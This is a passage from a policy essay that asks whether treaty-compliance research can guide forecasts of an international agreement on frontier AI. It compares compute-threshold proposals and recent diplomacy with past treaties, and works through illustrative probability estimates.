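Better evidence would come from cases where a feature changes but the problem and the states stay the same. The WTO is one such case. Since its Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in late 2019, a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. The trade rules did not change, so researchers can test whether members began to break them more often. But the pandemic and new tariff disputes came at about the same time, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of weaker enforcement. Some members have since set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but they are probably the members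 most committed to the rules.

A feature is also easier to study if governments adopt it for reasons unrelated to the partner. Since the mid-1990s, the EU has put human rights clauses in most of its new trade agreements as a matter of policy. If it insists on them whatever the partner's record, selection is a smaller worry than if each pair of governments bargained over the clause. Researchers would still need to check which countries refused an agreement to avoid the clause.

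Researchers can use chance to study parts of a treaty even when nobody can randomize the whole. The dates of the Human Rights Committee's rulings are unpredictable, so researchers can use them much as they use the lottery for the UN's human rights reviews. In both cases, they can measure only the effect of timing.

In a laboratory, researchers can vary an agreement's design. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which the economist Scott Barrett and a colleague had volunteers contribute chips to prevent a shared catastrophe. In some games, the players reviewed each other's pledges, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. The reviews led players to set a higher goal and pledge more, but barely raised their contributions. The problem was the same in every game, so its difficulty can't explain the result. But the players had no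 voters or industries to answer to, and a government that expects to negotiate with the same partners for decades may care more about breaking a pledge than a volunteer does.

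## Which past treaties resemble an agreement on frontier AI?

No past treaty closely resembles an agreement on frontier AI, and the nearest match depends on what governments would promise. A ban on large training projects between rival powers looks most like arms control, while controls on the necessary chips look more like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Existing AI agreements between governments resemble neither, because they hardly limit what anyone may build.

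### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organization, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report on those measures within two years. But the convention excludes national defense and most research on systems not yet available for use, and countries need not apply it to national security. It would therefore place few limits on training a new frontier model before its release. Countries oversee their own compliance and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

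The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included the United States but not China. At least three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention can't be in force in December 2026.

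In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They promised ways to shut systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text is a diplomatic statement, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so it is a political promise, not a treaty. The UN Secretary-General's call that month for a global framework creates no obligations unless governments negotiate one.

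In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They will also share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time of the talks (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

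Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control. These promises concern the use of AI and communication about it. Neither government has promised to build less AI, and in the same week the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

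### Two detailed proposals

Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. Most start with training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track research ideas.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any project above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and how the developer guards against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable.

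The right threshold is disputed. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. EU law uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose a systemic risk.

The power to pause is the treaty's main penalty, and it falls on developers more than on governments. It depends on tests that are not very reliable. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A pause would not stop a developer in a country outside the treaty, so the treaty would also need to give such countries a reason to join.

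Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such a system would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their agreement could last for decades. It has two thresholds:

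| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Members would locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites, track new ones from the factory and check how the chips were used. They would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips, and members could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

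States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and a cutoff of chips and chipmaking equipment. If these measures failed, members would disrupt the refusing state's AI project. Scher and colleagues think this pressure is necessary because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

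They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, that the United States would give up its lead by joining, and that inspections could expose secrets.

### How the proposals compare with past treaties

The table compares the proposals on features that may affect whether states keep a promise. An essential party is a state whose refusal could defeat the agreement's purpose. No study has measured all these features, so many entries are judgments, especially those on costs and gains.

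| Agreement | Enforcement | What outsiders or violators can lose | Essential parties | Can others see a breach? | Cost of restraint | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Sanctions, disruption of projects | Chips, AI infrastructure | United States and China at first, then any state able to train large models | Large training runs, probably; research, often not | Very high | Possibly enormous |
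| Scholefield and colleagues | Pauses | Chips, if members withhold them | States with leading developers | Training runs, probably; dangerous abilities, often not | Moderate, but high during a pause | Large |
| Trade (WTO) | Retaliation, though appeals can now block it | Low tariffs | Large economies | Usually | Moderate | Small to moderate |
| Climate (Kyoto, Paris) | Weak | Little | All large emitters | Usually, after a delay | High | Moderate |
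| Ozone (Montreal) | Trade restrictions | Trade in the chemicals, aid for substitutes | Main producers and users | Usually | Low once substitutes existed | Small |
| Human rights (UN treaties) | None | Almost nothing | None, since each state can act alone | Torture, often not | High for insecure leaders | High for some leaders |
| Missiles (INF Treaty) | The other side can rearm | The other side's restraint | Two | Usually, with inspections | Moderate | Large |
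| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | None in the treaty itself | Help with nuclear power | States able to build a bomb | Sometimes | Low for most states | Very large for a few |

The proposal by Scher and colleagues has stronger penalties than any past treaty in the table, but it would also require more of states. The stronger penalties alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the agreement would work.

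### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide. The 2022 review of 53 treaties shows how much the choice of class can matter. An agreement between rivals to limit a dangerous technology is a security treaty, and the review found no clear average effect for security treaties. A forecaster who sorts treaties by subject would therefore expect little from such an agreement.

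Someone who sorts past treaties by enforcement would be more hopeful, because most treaties with penalties covered trade or finance, where the average effect was positive, and the review also linked penalties to better results in other areas. The same agreement can therefore look weak or promising on the same data, depending on how the forecaster sorts the treaties.

None of the review's security treaties had penalties, so they are a poor guide to an AI agreement with strong penalties. Trade agreements are a poor guide too, because breaking a promise about tariffs does not give a government a military advantage over its rivals.

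Using a narrower class of treaties does not remove the disagreement, because it is still unclear how much the NPT, Kyoto or the Montreal Protocol achieved. A forecaster who picks a class after seeing how its treaties turned out can support almost any conclusion, so it is better to choose by the features of the problem and to try more than one class.

### The case for arms control

The United States and China are rivals, and both see AI as a source of military power. Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as obstacles to cooperation.

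Inspections of data centers could also expose military or commercial secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each gather their own evidence. This would reduce the need to trust an international body, but not the risk of spying.

The gain from cheating could also be larger than for most weapons. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret program had a 10 percent chance of success in a given period and cost 1 to attempt, while keeping the promise was worth 10. If the weapon is worth 50, the expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4, and good enough inspections can deter cheating. If superintelligence is worth 200 to the state that builds it first, the expected gain is 19. The state would then cheat even if its rival were certain to find out, because it would lose only the 10 from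 keeping the promise. Members would need a heavier penalty as well as better inspections.

But people disagree about whether superintelligence would be worth having. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody could control it, building it first would be worth nothing, and a government that believed them would have no reason to cheat. Governments never doubted that nuclear weapons gave their owners power. Evidence about the risks of AI could therefore improve compliance as much as inspectors could, at least if it convinced leaders on both sides.

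### The case for the ozone treaty

A few companies made most of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, and members could refuse to trade those chemicals with outsiders. AI chips offer similar leverage because they are expensive and specialized, a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and a few companies dominate their supply chain.

This comparison fits small countries better than it fits China. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may buy under license, because it is building its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but the threat of a cutoff will matter less as they catch up.

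The United States already withholds its best chips from China, even without an AI treaty. Access to chips could reward compliance only if Washington were willing to sell China more, which would be hard to combine with a policy of staying ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits as a threat to the recent improvement in relations.

Under the Montreal Protocol, refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A company barred from training larger models could still sell its existing ones, but it would have no obvious substitute for the more capable model it had planned. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is closer to the Montreal Protocol in this respect, since a developer that passed the treaty's audits could continue development.

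### Companies build the models

Private companies, rather than armies or ministries, build most frontier models. A government that joins an agreement would therefore be promising to control what companies do, as it does in a pollution treaty. It could try in good faith to comply and still fail if a company hid a project. It could also quietly break its promise by not checking companies carefully.

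Companies are in some ways easier to restrain than states, because they have to obey courts and their employees can report them to the authorities. If a government passes a strict law, that law may cause most of the change in companies' behavior, and the treaty's effect would be the difference between that law and the one the government would have passed anyway. Under the Council of Europe convention, each member can choose how to deal with companies. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its existing AI law, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

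The Paris Call lets companies sign alongside governments. But only companies that wanted to sign did so, which creates the same selection problem as when states join treaties.

### The case that no class fits

Limits on compute may weaken even if everyone obeys them. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after four years 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals don't weaken this way, because a ton of a chemical does not become much more harmful from year to year. Members of an AI agreement would have to keep lowering the limit, and some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed call for regular revisions. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods for the same reason, but that could be hard to enforce because a small team can do such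 research in an ordinary office.

Statistical studies also mostly estimate average effects, which may be the wrong measure here. A study would find a large average effect if a treaty stopped nine of ten AI developers, but the treaty would still have failed if the tenth built a superintelligence that nobody could control. The same result with large polluters would be a great success. The problem is smaller for more ordinary dangers from AI, such as models that help criminals, because fewer dangerous models would usually mean less harm.

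These differences are good reasons not to copy a number from any one past treaty, but a forecaster can still compare each part of an agreement with the treaty it most resembles. Rules on chip sales have a reasonable precedent in the ozone treaty, and limits on very large training runs have one in missile treaties. A ban on research is closer to a ban on torture, because violations can happen in private and outsiders may never hear of them.

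## How should the record change a forecast about an AI agreement?

The treaty record is a good reason to doubt that an agreement on frontier AI would restrain the states that joined it, but it doesn't justify putting the chance near zero. It contains very little evidence on whether governments will reach such an agreement.

A skeptic might argue that an AI agreement would probably not restrain development, because most of the treaties that researchers have measured show no clear effect and states would have unusually strong reasons to cheat on this one. The first state to build a far more capable system might gain a lasting advantage.

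### Skeptics and supporters

Few people have applied the statistics to AI, and skeptics usually argue from individual cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They point out that Germany broke the Versailles Treaty without serious consequences, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms control agreements. They expect China to cheat on an AI agreement while American companies obey it, because the rule of law is stronger in the United States. They would rather the United States and its allies denied rivals chips, software and talent. In 2023, R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argued similarly that no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries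 were developing AI.

The 2022 review of treaties appears more directly in debates on subjects other than AI. For example, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites it as a reason to doubt a vaccine agreement without enforcement. The nearest equivalent for AI is an analysis of Uppsala University's database of 128 arms control agreements, which participants carried out at a two-day workshop in April 2026. They examined what the agreements contain and which states joined, but not whether the agreements changed what states did.

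Supporters of a strict agreement reply that states share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, that inspectors could verify compliance, and that only a few states need to join at first. These replies mostly concern the skeptic's second step, the reasons to cheat, but the first step also has problems.

### From an average to a single treaty

The 2022 review pooled results in six policy areas and found no detectable effect in five. But small studies often miss real effects, so counting null results overstates how many treaties fail.

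Even a precise estimate of the treaties' average effect would not show how likely any one treaty is to work. If each of 20 treaties improves its members' conduct by 10 percent, the average effect is 10 percent and every treaty works. If five of them improve conduct by 40 percent and the other 15 do nothing, the average is still 10 percent, but only a quarter work. The review's 53 treaties could resemble either group.

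Individual cases can mislead too, because skeptics and supporters can each choose the ones that suit them. *AI and Arms Control* covers both successes and failures. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked well so far, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed.

The failures also had different causes. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. In contrast, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the Soviet Union's biological weapons program stayed secret until defectors exposed it. The convention it violated had no formal inspections. Better inspections might have helped in the Soviet case but not in the German one.

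Morrow's data on the laws of war give some support to the claim that democracies obey treaties while autocracies cheat. But in the same data, ratification also seemed to restrain non-democracies if the enemy had ratified too. The evidence for this is weak, but it is relevant to an agreement between the United States and China, which would bind both sides.

### How strong are the reasons to cheat?

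Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Even leaders who believed this might still race because they feared that their rivals would. The invented numbers below show how much one government values each outcome:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 2 |
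| It races | 4 | 3 |

This government prefers to hold back if its rival does (10 against 4), and to race if its rival races (3 against 2). A treaty that convinced each side that the other would hold back could end the race, even without penalties. But if the government thinks winning the race alone is worth 15 instead of 4, it will race whatever its rival does. The treaty would then need penalties, and inspections good enough to make them credible.

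So the argument from shared interests depends on what leaders believe about the danger, whether or not they are right. Washington's stated aim of staying ahead fits the second case better than the first. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might not see the danger, so it calls for monitoring and strict enforcement.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a ban could work without every country joining, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, other countries would find it almost impossible to make the best chips.

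Dodge and Hochberg want to use the same bottlenecks. They cite estimates that the West's advantage will last five to ten years, and point to leaks such as an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips. They disagree with MIRI mainly about China, since MIRI wants it as a founding member and they want to deny it the chips. MIRI's argument therefore answers worries about small countries well, but it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed.

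Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Counting chips and monitoring large data centers would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would not have to judge what each model is for, but they would still learn secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how fear of spying leads governments to restrict inspectors, which leaves more doubt about compliance and prompts demands for even more access.

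Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each country would get warning of the other's runs without having to stop its own. Even this would appeal to the leading country only if it did not expect a small lead to become permanent.

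### Will governments agree at all?

All the studies of treaty effects cover only treaties that governments concluded, so they can't show how often proposals become treaties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some experts think a ratified AI treaty is infeasible in the short to medium term and would prefer to work through existing institutions.

The Uppsala database gives a rough idea of how often states accept independent verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counted 17 new agreements with such verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. That is almost two a year in the 1990s and one every ten years over the next two decades. The later rate seems the better guide for a forecast, since relations between the great powers are now much worse than in the 1990s. Nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements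 had no oversight, so a future AI agreement might not have any either.

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, from 2023, gives one of the few explicit forecasts. It considers an agreement to regulate training runs, and assumes that leaders and the public in both the United States and China have become very worried about AI and that campaigners are pushing hard for a deal. On those assumptions, it gives a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would want to negotiate seriously and, if they did, a 70 percent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The combined chance of serious negotiations with China is therefore about 40 percent. These estimates are judgments, because the paper found no good reference class for how often proposed agreements happen.

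The evidence on how long negotiations take is better. The forecast uses five reference classes, whose average negotiation times range from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 years for richer countries' nuclear inspection agreements. The weighted average is 4.5 years, which the author lowered to four because frightened governments might negotiate faster.

### Partial effects and slow effects

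A 15 percent cut would be a success for a pollution treaty but might achieve very little for a ban on superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not mean 5 percent fewer deaths, because a superintelligence built by the remaining researchers could still kill everyone.

Suppose ten projects each have a 20 percent chance of building such a system, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

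1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89 percent.

With ten projects, a treaty that cuts each project's chance by 15 percent, from 20 to 17 percent, lowers the overall chance only from 89 to 84 percent. A treaty that cuts each project's chance by 90 percent, to 2 percent, lowers the overall chance to 18 percent. With only two projects, the same 90 percent cut would lower the overall chance from 36 to 4 percent, which is a good argument for concentrating on the few states with the most chips. Smaller effects would still have some value if they delayed a dangerous system while researchers worked on making it safe.

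Treaties also tend to work slowly. Isaksen measured the effects of pollution treaties after five and ten years, and Dutt found that the effect of WTO membership on trade grew over time. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. The inspection rules for chemical weapons, by contrast, have changed little since 1997.

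The slow effects in past studies may be a poor guide to an AI agreement, though, because a company can cancel a training run in a day, while replacing power plants takes years. IMF members that accepted Article VIII seem to have changed their behavior within about a year. The greater danger is that the agreement will come too late. As training methods improve, a compute limit that negotiators chose at the start of 4.5 years of talks could be far too loose by the time they signed.

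Members could also cheat quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest frontier data center so far was built in about four months. Finke recommends letting a state leave an AI agreement with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. But this would also let a member leave quickly for worse reasons. Finke assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips, and expects reputation to be their main reason to comply.

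### Two illustrative forecasts

The probabilities in both of these examples are invented. The first is a chain of events that must all happen for an agreement to restrain AI development. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the essential states join. If they join, there is a 0.5 chance that the terms bind, meaning that they forbid something the members would otherwise do. If the terms bind, there is a 0.5 chance that the members keep them. The chance of success is

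0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent.

This answer is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising each probability by 0.2 gives 24.5 percent, and lowering each by 0.2 gives 0.9 percent. Reasonable people could easily disagree by 0.2 about every step.

Forecasters can also go wrong by estimating each step separately, because the same event may affect all of them. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of an AI accident that frightens governments. After an accident, the three probabilities would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Without one, they would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaged over both cases, they are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, but the chance of success is now

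0.25 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.156,

or about 16 percent, twice the earlier answer.

Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, because states join more readily when a treaty requires little of them. Suppose negotiators are equally likely to write strict or weak terms, and the essential states have a 10 percent chance of accepting strict terms and a 50 percent chance of accepting weak ones. The average chance of joining is still 30 percent, but the chance of getting strict terms that the states accept is only 5 percent. If they then have a 50 percent chance of keeping those terms, the chance of success is 2.5 percent.

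The second forecast assumes that an agreement already exists and starts from a reference class. Suppose one in four comparable treaties works, so the odds of success are 1 to 3. The forecaster then learns that the agreement has an enforcement mechanism. If such mechanisms are twice as common among treaties that work as among those that don't, the odds double to 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance.

The table shows how this answer changes with the starting odds and with how much more common enforcement is among treaties that work:

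| Starting odds | Equally common | Twice as common | Four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The record does not determine either input. The 2022 review reports average effects, not the share of treaties that work, and its evidence on enforcement is thin. A forecaster should also adjust for states' strong reasons to cheat on an AI agreement. If those reasons halve the odds, the forecast returns to 25 percent.

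The 40 percent is consistent with the 7.5 percent because it assumes that governments have reached an agreement. Using 0.4 instead of 0.5 for the last step of the chain gives 6 percent. That may be enough to justify pursuing a treaty if success would prevent a catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to rely on an existing treaty would need to use the 40 percent, and might still find it too low.

### Early signs

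An early sign is informative if it would be much more likely under an agreement that will work than under one that won't. Signing is a weak sign by this standard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of governments that will comply sign, but so do 60 percent of those that won't. Signing is then 1.5 times as likely among those that will comply, so it raises the odds of compliance from 2:3 to only 1:1, or from 40 to 50 percent. If half of those that will comply admit inspectors to their most sensitive data centers, but only 5 percent of the others do, admitting them raises the same 2:3 odds to 20:3, or 87 percent. A step that requires a large concession is better evidence than one that requires little, because governments that won't comply are much less likely than others to take it.

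Ratifying a treaty is harder than signing it because ratification usually requires support at home. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found that treaties with more verification mechanisms did not have a larger share of signatories that failed to ratify. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement with inspections, though states that feared inspections may never have signed. The paper also cites an assessment that found average compliance of 53 percent with companies' voluntary AI promises to the White House. Promises like those in the Paris Call are therefore weak evidence of what companies will do.

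Before a treaty exists, governments could show they are serious by testing inspection methods together. The scientists who helped design verification for the nuclear test ban spent two decades on joint tests, and Daley thinks tests for AI would need much shorter cycles. A test at an ordinary commercial data center would be less informative than one at a site that also does military work. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to share testing methods, which is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors.

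Once an agreement is in force, the members' response to the first known violation will help show how committed they are. Penalizing a powerful state or one of their own allies would be stronger evidence than penalizing a small, isolated state. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that states tend not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A penalty may come too late if a company has already trained and copied a forbidden model.

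The most direct evidence would be training runs that companies gave up. A company may cancel a run because it is short of money or chips, so the best cases would be runs it had already paid for and could have completed. Researchers could also check whether there were more runs just below the legal limit, and fewer just above it, than before the agreement. That pattern would show that the limit had changed what companies did, but not that AI had become less dangerous, because the companies might have found ways to build equally capable models with less compute.
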